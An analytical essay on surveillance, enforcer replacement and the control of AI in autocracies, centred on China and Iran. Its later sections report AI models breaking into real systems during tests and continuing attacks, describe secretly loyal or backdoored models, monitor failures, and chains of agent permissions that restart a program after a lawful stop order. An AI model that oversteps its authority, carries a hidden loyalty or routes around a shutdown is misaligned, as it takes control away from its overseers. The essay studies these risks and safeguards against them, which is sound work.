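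People who run a system can also use it for their own purposes. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly protected themselves from an embarrassing protest by turning bank depositors' Covid health codes red, which stopped the depositors from travelling to protest about their frozen savings.

Officials under surveillance may be powerful enough to stop it. Xiong mentions an earlier anti-corruption system called "Zero Trust", which could search more than 150 government databases and cover 60 million public officials. Several provinces reportedly suspended it because it was "too efficient". The claim is second-hand, but the motive is plausible, because those who decide whether to keep such a system are often among the people it would investigate.

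A ruler can respond by giving surveillance tools to several organisations, so that the police, state security and the inspectors all watch one another. According to a recent argument about politics inside autocracies, this lowers the risk of a coup but worsens conflict between factions, because digital tools are more powerful than older ones and more people have them. The public version is a short conference abstract that gives no evidence, but a hypothetical example shows why the risk of a coup might fall. Suppose each service has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a plot. If five services work independently, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will notice. If one of the five joins the plot, there is still a 59 per cent chance that at least one of the other four will notice, whereas a ruler whose only service joined the plot would get no warning.

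The same five services can also collect damaging information about one another's leaders and patrons. After Bo Xilai's fall in 2012, press reports claimed that officials in Chongqing had tapped a telephone call to Hu Jintao, then China's leader. Nobody has confirmed this publicly. If it is true, Bo, a provincial politician, was using the police's tools to find out what the national leadership thought of him, and was not necessarily planning a coup.

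Better monitoring probably makes this conflict worse by uncovering more offences than the leadership can punish. If inspectors have evidence against thousands of officials, somebody has to choose which cases to pursue, and every official in the files has a reason to keep that person happy. Xi can decide the cases of a few senior figures himself, but for everyone else he depends on the people who sort the alerts. They can protect an ally by giving his file low priority.

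## Technology that replaces the enforcers

A ruler who cannot trust the people who sort the alerts could try to do without them. Enforcer replacement is the use of technology to do work that human enforcers did, so that fewer people must obey. Several writers on AI expect it to free rulers from an old restraint. Their argument goes like this:

1. Repression needs the cooperation of many people.
2. Those people may refuse, and this possibility restrains the ruler.
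3. Machines can do their work.
4. So the restraint weakens as machines take over.

The argument also assumes that the machines will obey the ruler rather than whoever builds or runs them. The third premise is the easiest to check against present evidence, and how well it holds varies a great deal between watching people, sorting information, deciding whom to detain and using force.

### A gradual version and a deliberate one

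*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Security forces can restrain a government by refusing particular orders, as organisations or as individuals. They can also overthrow it, or let somebody else do so, if it harms them or the part of the population they come from. AI weakens both restraints by taking over the security forces' jobs.

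In this version, adopting AI makes governments less dependent on people, even if nobody plans to seize power. Governments adopt it to keep up with rival states, to save money, and because well-controlled AI systems do not take bribes or build a following. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with oil-rich states, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they do not need to tax them.

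In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) are more worried about a person using AI to take power. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and a working population. AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of these people, and a ruler who took power this way could then replace his closest allies. They write mainly about democracies but think the danger also applies to autocracies. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they described these capabilities as far beyond the AI of the time.

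A ruler would benefit long before machines replaced every officer. Suppose he has 1,500 officers and a crackdown takes 1,000. The crackdown fails if more than a third of the officers refuse. If machines reduce the number needed to 300, it can go ahead even if 80 per cent refuse, and he can pick the 300 he trusts most. A writer in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, similarly argues that the commander of an automated police force has to win over fewer officers.

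Machines would be especially useful to a ruler with a small, loyal guard. In the earlier example based on Paine's model, the ruler had a 50 per cent chance of survival with a weak force that always fought for him, and 40 per cent with a stronger but less loyal army. If drones and software made the loyal force more likely to win, they could raise his chance of survival to, say, 70 per cent. But he would depend heavily on a few people, who could demand more from him or use the same machines against him. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

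Refusal is an unreliable restraint, which weakens the second premise. One general's refusal did not stop the crackdown in Beijing in 1989. Refusal mattered more in East Germany that autumn, when many offices held back together. Officers hardly ever openly refuse everyday work, such as visiting a dissident or checking an identity card, though they may shirk it. A ruler who automates such work mainly saves money and avoids laziness and theft.

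### How many people China's surveillance needs

In *‘The Sentinel State’*, an interview with Kuo, Minxin Pei estimates that China has about 100,000 political police. The Stasi employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6 per cent of East Germany's population. At that ratio, China would have 8.4 million secret police.

China has 84 times fewer secret police officers than it would at the Stasi's ratio, a gap of more than eight million. Pei explains that China spreads the work among many organisations and relies on a huge number of informants. Cheung's *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State* (2024) gives an estimate of as many as 15 million active informants. Adding them to the political police gives about one officer or informant for every 93 people in China, compared with Greitens's figure of one for every 67 in East Germany. Most of the gap disappears once informants are included, so it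 does not show that technology has replaced millions of officers.

The comparison is rough, partly because the Stasi's staff included foreign spies, passport officers and bodyguards, whose Chinese counterparts work for other organisations. Most of China's informants also do little that resembles spying on dissidents. According to Pei, 97 per cent of the information from the largest group concerns general conditions in society, and only about 3 per cent is what officials call "enemy intelligence", such as the activities of a known dissident. Even so, China seems to have moved most of this labour outside the secret police instead of eliminating it.

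The grid workers, whom managers track by smartphone, add to the number. Pei says each is responsible for roughly 1,000 people, so covering the whole country would take about 1.4 million of them.

Pei thinks that technology is easier to evade than informants are. A hat and mask can defeat a facial recognition camera, and aluminium foil can stop the police from tracking a phone, but nobody can be sure which colleague is an informant. Cameras also need constant cleaning because China is dusty, and local governments, which pay most of the cost, are short of money. Some of this may be out of date, because developers have trained facial recognition on masked faces since the pandemic. The point about informants is less dated, because street cameras cannot pick up private conversations such as those between friends over dinner.

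Pei thinks the technology has its uses. If someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai and turns on a phone, the Shanghai police can know at once that the person has arrived. The Stasi would have needed a team of officers to follow the same traveller. Machines have already replaced a good deal of the human work of tracking a known person's movements.

Sorting information is probably the next task that technology will take over. Pei said in 2024 that it was difficult to combine all the reports from the grids. Doing so mostly means reading many short texts and noticing when several concern the same thing. Language models have since become much better at this, though they will still miss anything the grid workers leave out.

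### Does surveillance save labour or create it?

Software that finds more suspects also creates more work for the officers who deal with them. Suppose a police force has 60 officers who watch people and 40 who visit or arrest them, and software cuts the work of watching by three quarters. With the same number of cases, the force needs only 15 watchers and 40 others, or 55 officers instead of 100. But if the software also doubles the number of cases, the force needs 110 officers, more than it had at the start, even though each case takes only a little more than half as much labour.

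In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu found evidence that China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system, created extra work for police even as it automated monitoring. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

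About 40 prefectures completed this first phase by 2005, while some 280 took longer. Xu used data up to 2007 to compare how security spending changed in the two groups' counties. Counties with completed systems spent 11.6 per cent more on their police, prosecutors and courts. A different method, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, gives 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds on the effect. Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties with completed systems, which Xu sees as a sign that their governments could now target opponents instead of buying general support.

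The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, and the county figures exclude that spending, so the cost of the computers alone does not explain the increase. Counties could have spent the extra money on more officers, but also on better pay or new vehicles, and Xu has no staffing figures.

The second phase added street cameras. Xu used a list of known political prisoners to compare 660 pilot counties with the rest between 2006 and 2017. A pilot county with a completed system detained about 0.1 more political activists a year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Across all the pilot counties, this amounts to roughly 63 more known detentions a year, although many others probably never reached the list. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents had learned to hide.

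In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found signs of the opposite effect on labour. Local police across China hired significantly fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is consistent with AI replacing some patrols but still needing people to analyse its output. However, police may also have hired fewer people because they had spent the money on software. The result covers only new hires, so it does not show whether the total number of police staff fell.

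The AI that these forces bought seems to reduce unrest. Cities with more unrest buy more AI, so simply comparing cities would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead studied whether police AI weakened the effect of weather, since some weather makes unrest more likely regardless of what the police have bought. The weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger. An increase of the same size in AI and high-resolution cameras together halved the effect. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments.

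The two studies are compatible. Databases and early cameras gave the police more people to stop, while facial recognition may have replaced some of the work of patrolling and watching. A force might also hire fewer people and pay them more. But neither study counts the informants and neighbourhood workers who do much of the work, so it is unclear whether surveillance has reduced the total number of people the Party relies on.

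Xu ends by suggesting that digital surveillance should ease the coercive agent dilemma by lowering the risk of a military takeover. Xu reasons that surveillance needs fewer human agents, who might threaten the ruler, and stops protests before he has to call in the army. Xu did not test this, and the higher spending on police is a reason to doubt that surveillance needs fewer agents. The claim about the army is more plausible, since police are less able than soldiers to stage a coup.

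Fieldwork helps explain why the neighbourhood staff are still there. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *The Social Foundation of Digital Control*, studied four urban and rural communities during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the authorities used phone-based health codes to control movement. Communities with strong social networks kept effective control even with limited digital tools, while those with weak networks struggled despite advanced equipment. Four communities are too few to give a general rule. However, many residents wanted protection from the virus and so probably cooperated more than they would have with a search for dissidents, which makes it more striking that technology did poorly without local helpers.

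### Deciding whom to detain

The health codes also show how a machine can take over a decision but leave its enforcement to people. A red code could confine people to their homes without any officer considering the case, but guards, station staff and neighbourhood workers still had to read the code and turn people away.

Software may have made enforcement easier. A guard who turns someone away because a screen shows red can tell himself that the decision wasn't his. If so, software could make enforcers less likely to refuse orders without replacing them.

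Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a trade-off in how much autonomy to give such systems. If the software acts without human review, nobody catches its false alarms. If a person has to check each alert, the alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive.

The delay from human checking is probably temporary. A language model can read a case file in seconds, so a government could use one to review alerts and send only the doubtful cases to officers. Mistakes are harder to prevent, because a model that reviews another model's work may make the same ones. For example, if both were trained on old police records, both may flag harmless religious practice as suspicious.

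Leaders may also want to keep the decision to crack down for themselves. Protests against Covid restrictions broke out on a Saturday in November 2022, when many officials were off duty. According to Pei, officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing, so the authorities lost much of the first 24 hours, when a crackdown might have prevented similar protests elsewhere. Better cameras would not have helped much, because the officials could already see the crowd. Software with permission to order arrests might have acted within minutes. But if leaders will not let Shanghai's police chief order a crackdown, they have reason to be wary of letting software maintained by his staff do so.

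### Iran in January 2026

Iran's government installed AI-equipped street cameras after the protests that began in 2022, to identify women who broke the rules on covering their hair. Many women kept defying the rules. In January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the revolution of 1979, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. The government put them down with live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died, though estimates made so soon after a crackdown are uncertain.

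Iran is the hardest case for the claim that machines can take over repression. Cameras can identify protesters but cannot clear a street, and the threat of identification deters people much less in a very large crowd. If the police can question 5,000 people a day, they would need 200 days to question a million marchers, so each marcher can reasonably expect to escape punishment for a long time. Pei describes a similar limit in China, where the authorities' blacklist covers about 1 per cent of the population. He thinks an increase to 2 per cent could overwhelm the system.

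Iran's cameras were a weak test of what surveillance can do, because the government had aimed them at women's clothing, whereas China's system combines cameras with informants, grid workers and a long record of who has caused trouble before. Nor can anyone count the protests that surveillance prevented. Beraja and colleagues' results suggest that facial recognition can reduce ordinary local unrest, but Iran's experience suggests that the outcome depends on people with guns once a movement has become enormous.

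Those people obeyed, so the crackdown also counts against relying on the second premise, since the possibility of refusal did not prevent a massacre. Iran's leaders may have used foreign militias because they worried that their own forces would refuse, as foreigners have fewer friends and relatives in the crowd. Or they may have needed more men. If they did doubt their own forces, they had a reason to want machines as well as foreign fighters, the older solution.

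### What robots could do by late 2026

Software cannot push back a crowd, search a flat or hold a prisoner, so replacing the people who do this work requires robots. At the end of 2026 the best robots could do some factory work and were improving very quickly, but they failed at many ordinary household tasks.

In November Google DeepMind described a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. They succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not publish the number of attempts or the robots' speed. The brackets were all of a known type and stayed where the robots put them.

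General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test on a simulated G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks, kept its notes and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, but together they got only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into a washing machine.

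Clothes are difficult for robots to handle because they change shape when touched. A person resisting arrest also changes position, and is trying to get away. The robot would have to hold the person without causing serious injury. The laundry result therefore suggests that robots were still far from making safe arrests in November 2026, although none of these trials tested a robot on a person.

AI models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots and repeats each task 30 times. The average success rate rose from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

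Other tests show the same acceleration. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 per cent in the next three months. If the pace since September continues, Playground expects the best system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year, for about $12 each. This forecast extends only three months of progress over a year, and Playground sells robot evaluations. Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

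How well a language model can operate a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned the basic movements. A police force could therefore use a language model to choose what a robot does and a separate system to control its walking, without needing one system that could do everything.

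Police have so far used robots mostly for surveillance. AnBot, a robot with cameras and an electric-shock device, began patrolling Shenzhen's airport in 2016. Lawfare describes a 400-pound cone-shaped robot in New York with a 360-degree camera and 16 microphones, and reports that about a dozen other American police departments use the same model. Such a robot can replace an officer who keeps watch in a station, but human officers still have to respond to incidents.

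Shooting at a crowd takes much less dexterity than making an arrest. A drone only has to fly and aim, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones with software that can steer them in the last part of an attack. If drones that can kill protesters arrive before robots that can arrest them, a ruler who got rid of his riot police too early would have to choose between leaving a crowd in place and causing a massacre. Dropping tear gas from drones, as Israeli forces did on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, would partly solve this problem. Human operators can still refuse orders, but a ruler needs few operators and can choose them carefully, and they work at a distance from the people they attack.

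### Which work could go next

Office work is the easiest to automate because the information is already digital. A language model can summarise grid workers' reports, match them with phone records and draft the paperwork for a detention. Police forces could probably do much more of this with the models they have now. The main obstacles are bad records and officials who do not want to share them.

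Software can also punish people without physical force. The Golden Shield already detected when a petitioner booked a ticket, and a similar system could cancel the ticket instead of sending an officer. It could also block payments or disconnect a phone. This would save a lot of labour against a few thousand known activists, but it might backfire if used against millions of people, since someone who can no longer travel, shop or call home has less to lose by joining a protest.

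Some of the work of police informants would be easier to automate than the rest. Drawing on a police history from Shaanxi province, Pei reports that about 40 per cent of informants there watch places such as stations, airports and shopping malls. Cameras could do part of this job. About half collect general information, and their handlers regularly ask them what they have heard. A chatbot could ask thousands of informants the same question every evening. The remaining 10 per cent infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. AI could do some of this online, but a machine cannot yet attend a church meeting in someone's home and pass for a member of the congregation.

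Robots could take over patrols and routine guard duty next, once they are reliable and cheap enough, because these jobs consist largely of walking, looking and calling for help. Arrests, house searches and hand-to-hand crowd control will probably take longer to automate, though how much longer is hard to predict. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a test that robots passed within months says he "wildly underestimated" what they could do. He had expected tasks such as inserting a key to require a sense of touch, but robots learned to do them from video demonstrations alone.

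If automation follows roughly this order, machines will replace clerks, informant handlers and patrol officers before they replace armed units. People in these jobs are unlikely to overthrow a ruler, and most would never have to decide whether to fire on a crowd. A ruler could therefore automate much of his police force and still depend on the same soldiers and bodyguards. Armed drones are the most likely exception, because they could replace some of the people who shoot while people are still needed to make arrests.

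## Who controls the machines: engineers, suppliers and the AI itself

Drones have no family ties to the crowd, but people still have to launch, maintain and program them. Any of these people might turn the drones on the ruler, disable them in a crisis or sell access to them. These risks correspond to the coups, desertion and capture that rulers fear from their police. Replacing enforcers with machines therefore moves the dilemma to a smaller, more technical group, and possibly to the AI systems as well.

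### Ten commanders or two

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crackdown needs ten commanders and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. All ten would obey only 35 per cent of the time. If machines cut the number of commanders needed to two, both would obey 81 per cent of the time.

Needing fewer people makes both repression and a coup easier. A plotter who needs ten recruits, each with a 0.5 probability of joining, has about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting all ten. If he needs only two, the chance is 25 per cent. In this example the plot becomes about 250 times as likely to succeed, compared with about twice as likely for the order.

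These figures are based on the assumptions that people decide independently and that one refusal is enough to stop the order or the plot. The table shows what happens to the plot when either is false.

| | Ten people needed | Two people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order succeeds | 35% | 81% |
| Plot succeeds | 0.1% | 25% |
| Plot succeeds if everyone makes the same choice | 50% | 50% |
| Plot succeeds if the plotter can choose from twice as many people and nobody reports him | 59% | 69% |

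If officers copy one another, a large force is no harder to win over than a small one. In the last row, a plotter can approach 20 commanders, needs any ten of them, and can count on the others to keep quiet, so his chances are better than even. Much of the protection a ruler gets from having many commanders therefore comes from mutual surveillance. When officers report one another, the first refusal exposes the plot, and the plotter's chance falls back to 0.1 per cent.

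Surveillance does much less to protect a two-person team. The plotter still succeeds a quarter of the time. Once both people have joined the plot, nobody on the team is left to report him, so the ruler needs somebody outside the team to watch it.

Coups can be very small. Davidson and colleagues cite one by 60 soldiers in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and one by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Such coups succeed when the rest of the army stays out, and an automated army has fewer people who could step in.

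The ruler can improve his odds by choosing the two people he trusts most. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot that needed them both, it would succeed 1 per cent of the time. But closeness to the ruler is an unreliable guide to loyalty, as Xi Jinping's purge of his aide Zhong Shaojun showed.

### Officials and engineers who hold access

A ruler might want machines that obey only him. Davidson and colleagues call such systems "singularly loyal", and think a head of state could demand them by citing his legal position as commander-in-chief. He would still need engineers to build the system that recognises his orders, and somebody to take over if he fell ill. Whoever held the backup credentials would be more dangerous than an ordinary deputy, because software that checks only credentials would obey a usurper at once, while soldiers might hesitate.

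An engineer with access can redirect the machines, switch them off during an uprising, or take bribes to remove names from a watch list. The ruler may also struggle to judge the engineer's excuses. If the engineer says a software fault has grounded the drones, the ruler needs another engineer to check.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats insiders as one of the main threats to advanced AI systems, alongside foreign states. It recommends strict access limits and logs that nobody can alter. The logs should work well against an engineer who sells favours, because they record who changed the watch list. They are less useful in a coup, which may be over before anyone reads them.

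It can also be hard to tell who misused a system. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six government AI systems, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang. They found that the systems' authoritarian effects came from choices by developers, administrators and users. Users often ignored the rules on human oversight, and fragmented systems escaped scrutiny because accountability was spread so widely. Their concern is the public, but a ruler investigating his own officials would have the same difficulty. He might not be able to tell whether a name was missing from a watch list because of a developer's error, an administrator's favour or an officer's mistake.

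### When harmless permissions combine

Even a ruler who checks every official and every program separately can miss a danger that comes from several of them together. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, show this with a small model of a military computer system. The government has lawfully ordered a high-risk autonomous program to stop. Five AI agents run the infrastructure, each with a reasonable job. Two chains of permitted actions can start the program again:

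- **Copying the program.** The scheduling agent classifies the program as critical and creates a standby copy, which the stop order does not cover. The continuity agent, which keeps services running, then starts the copy.
- **Voiding the order.** The planning agent designates the program as critical. The cyber-defence agent flags the official who issued the order as missing from the emergency roster, which makes the order void. The continuity agent then restarts the original program.

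No agent can defeat the stop alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of the five agents can, counting single agents as groups. Eight of those 10 include both the scheduling and continuity agents. The other two include the planning, cyber-defence and continuity agents but not the scheduling agent. The agents also rely on four emergency powers, each approved by a different office. No single power is enough, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are.

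The government may not notice, because its records still show the stop in force. If it does notice and repeats the order, the continuity agent can restart the program again. Sahoo and Shenk find that a lasting stop must also remove the power to restart the program, no later than the moment it halts. Another solution is to record the stop where the agents cannot change it and to block any restart that the system cannot check against that record. This also blocks legitimate programs when the record is unavailable.

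A government can own the computers without controlling them. Under Sahoo and Shenk's definition, it has effective control only if it knows what the system is doing, can give an order the system recognises, can have the order carried out in time, and can confirm the result with evidence from another source.

Dividing permissions among more agents does not help by itself, because a group can do whatever its members' combined permissions allow. It can help if the rules depend on who is acting. For example, a rule could stop an agent from acting on an emergency that it declared itself.

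Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for an invented system whose agents follow fixed rules. They ran no experiment and claim no political result. Officials and commanders would still have to decide whom to obey because, as Sahoo and Shenk write, "Political power is not stored in a data centre." But the model shows how a ruler could lose control of his machines without anyone planning it. The first faction to notice the loss of control could then exploit it.

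### Suppliers and secret loyalties

A company that updates the software in every police drone can change all the drones at once, whereas an arms dealer has little control over a rifle after selling it. The company can use this power openly, by threatening to withhold updates until the government pays more, or covertly, by building a secret loyalty into an AI system, which is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent controller.

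Davidson and colleagues compare an AI system with a secret loyalty to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. They think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though an official, an employee or a foreign state could also be behind it. A secret loyalty is more flexible than an ordinary backdoor, which produces a fixed response to a particular trigger. The system would look for chances to help whoever it secretly serves and otherwise behave normally.

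The danger grows as AI systems take over building their successors. Davidson and colleagues describe how one secretly loyal generation could pass its loyalty to the next, until it reached the systems the army uses. The person who gave the first instruction might need no recruits, and few others, if any, would have to know about the loyalty.

So far, researchers have shown only limited versions of secret loyalty in AI models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour a particular party under certain conditions. Auditors with a realistic level of access, who could only question the models, could not tell them from ordinary ones. The same article cites the discovery in July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI, which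 Musk controls, said this was unintended. The case shows that a widely used model can favour one person without its users knowing, whether or not anyone planned it.

Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf across many different situations. Models are improving quickly, so this limit may not last long.

Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards:

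- **Rules for the AI.** Developers should train systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a secret loyalty.
- **Divided command.** No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should use AI from several independent developers.
- **Divided development.** Different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review the code. A digital fingerprint of the finished model would reveal later tampering. These controls should bind senior executives too.
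- **Independent audits.** Auditors should see the training data and the inside of the model. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

These safeguards were written for democracies, and an autocrat would find some of them awkward. He could divide control by requiring three officials to approve every order. With the probabilities used earlier, his own orders would then succeed 73 per cent of the time, and a plot among the three officials would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. Adding more officials makes a coup harder but repression less reliable, as it did with human commanders. He could instead give several officials the power to stop the machines, but any one of them could then halt a crackdown by the whole force. A model trained to follow the law might also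 refuse an illegal order from the ruler.

### AI systems that exceed their orders

An AI system may also do something that neither its owner nor its supplier wanted. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

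In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway. The model assumed this was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

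In July, Anthropic had said these were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It now also blames "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and kept trying to complete the task even when that could cause harm. When researchers reran part of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model continued its attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

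The models were running without their usual safeguards, and their task was to carry out a cyberattack. They did not hide their actions, work with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the task. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

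Other organisations have seen similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

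These cases are good evidence that AI can exceed its authority, although they come from tests rather than police work. The models behaved more like an overzealous officer than one who deserts or changes sides, but overzealous officers can also be dangerous to a ruler. A police system that reasoned the same way might treat a real crowd as part of an exercise, and a needless massacre could turn a small protest into a national uprising.

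In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people by threatening and imprisoning them, but they cannot imprison a program, which may be able to move or copy itself. They also appeal to loyalty, honour and sacrifice, but an AI agent can only simulate these, so Veitch concludes that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in human terms.

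That may be true, but a ruler needs obedience more than loyalty. He can also retrain or delete a program that disappoints him, as long as he still controls the computers it runs on. Veitch's argument is stronger on two other points. Anthropic's incidents support the warning that autonomous systems behave unpredictably. And because a program has no stake in the regime and can work just as well for the next government, the ruler cannot secure it with the rewards he gives to police chiefs.

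### Auditing, duplicating and dividing machines

A ruler can rerun a machine's decision under different conditions, whereas he cannot rerun a coup to find out what a general would have done with better odds. Anthropic restarted its models from particular points in the incidents, changed the evidence they were given and compared the results. One research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

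Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, compares a closely monitored AI to a sleeper agent attached to a brain scanner while a team watches for suspicious thoughts. The owner can also remove any channel the AI could use to communicate privately. Banerjee estimates that only about 25 people are high-priority suspects for being the person a model is secretly loyal to, so auditors can test whether it gives each of them special treatment. A ruler's list of suspects should include his own security chiefs.

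The ruler can also buy models from several companies and have them check one another's work. Suppose each of three models has an independent 10 per cent chance of a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one is compromised is 27 per cent, but the chance that all three are is only 0.1 per cent. Using more suppliers makes the ruler more likely to buy a compromised model, but also more likely to have an uncompromised one that can expose it.

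Banerjee sees two ways that cross-checking between companies' models could fail. One person might compromise every company, or one company might get so far ahead that no other company's model can check its work. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not. Cross-checking is also weaker against accidental misbehaviour, because companies that face the same technical problems may make the same mistakes.

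Monitoring software can fail too. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated, but its newer live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone with access to the training process could tamper with the monitor as well as the model.

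Machines are easier to inspect than generals, but most rulers cannot inspect them personally. They need auditors skilled enough to find a hidden loyalty in a machine, and some of those auditors would also know how to hide one.

### China's Party-supervised suppliers

China buys much of its police technology from domestic companies over which the Party has great influence. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, built the Xinjiang platform and controls Hikvision, a leading maker of surveillance cameras. Many private companies have Party branches, and a 2017 law requires all organisations to assist state intelligence work. The leadership can also punish executives who defy it. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them.

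A Chinese supplier therefore has little power to bargain with Beijing or abandon it in a crisis. Using domestic companies also makes it harder for a foreign government to cut off updates or plant a secret loyalty in the AI. However, models trained on the open internet can still learn from material that foreigners have tampered with.

Party supervision is less useful against hidden software changes. A Party secretary inside a company may not understand the code, and may have more to gain from the company's success than from reporting a problem. Some of the Party's overseers in the army put personal gain ahead of their duties by helping to sell promotions.

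Supervision can also make it harder for suppliers to check one another. Cross-checking works only if no single person can influence all the suppliers, but a Chinese security chief might be able to. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the chief would compromise all three suppliers in the earlier example, the chance of having no honest model would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent. The Ministry of State Security could be especially well placed to compromise suppliers if, as reported, it also helps Chinese companies obtain advanced chips.

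Local purchasing reduces this danger somewhat. Cities and provinces buy many of their own police systems, so a plotter would have to tamper with a large number of them to control the whole country. But having many separate systems also makes them harder to audit and gives local officials more chances to profit from them. If Beijing replaced them with one national system, its auditors would have less to check, but anyone who secretly controlled that system would control it across the whole country.

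The leadership could have the models tested by the discipline inspectors, who answer to a different chain of command from the police. But the inspectors would need engineers who understand the most advanced systems, and many of the best candidates probably work for the companies that build them.
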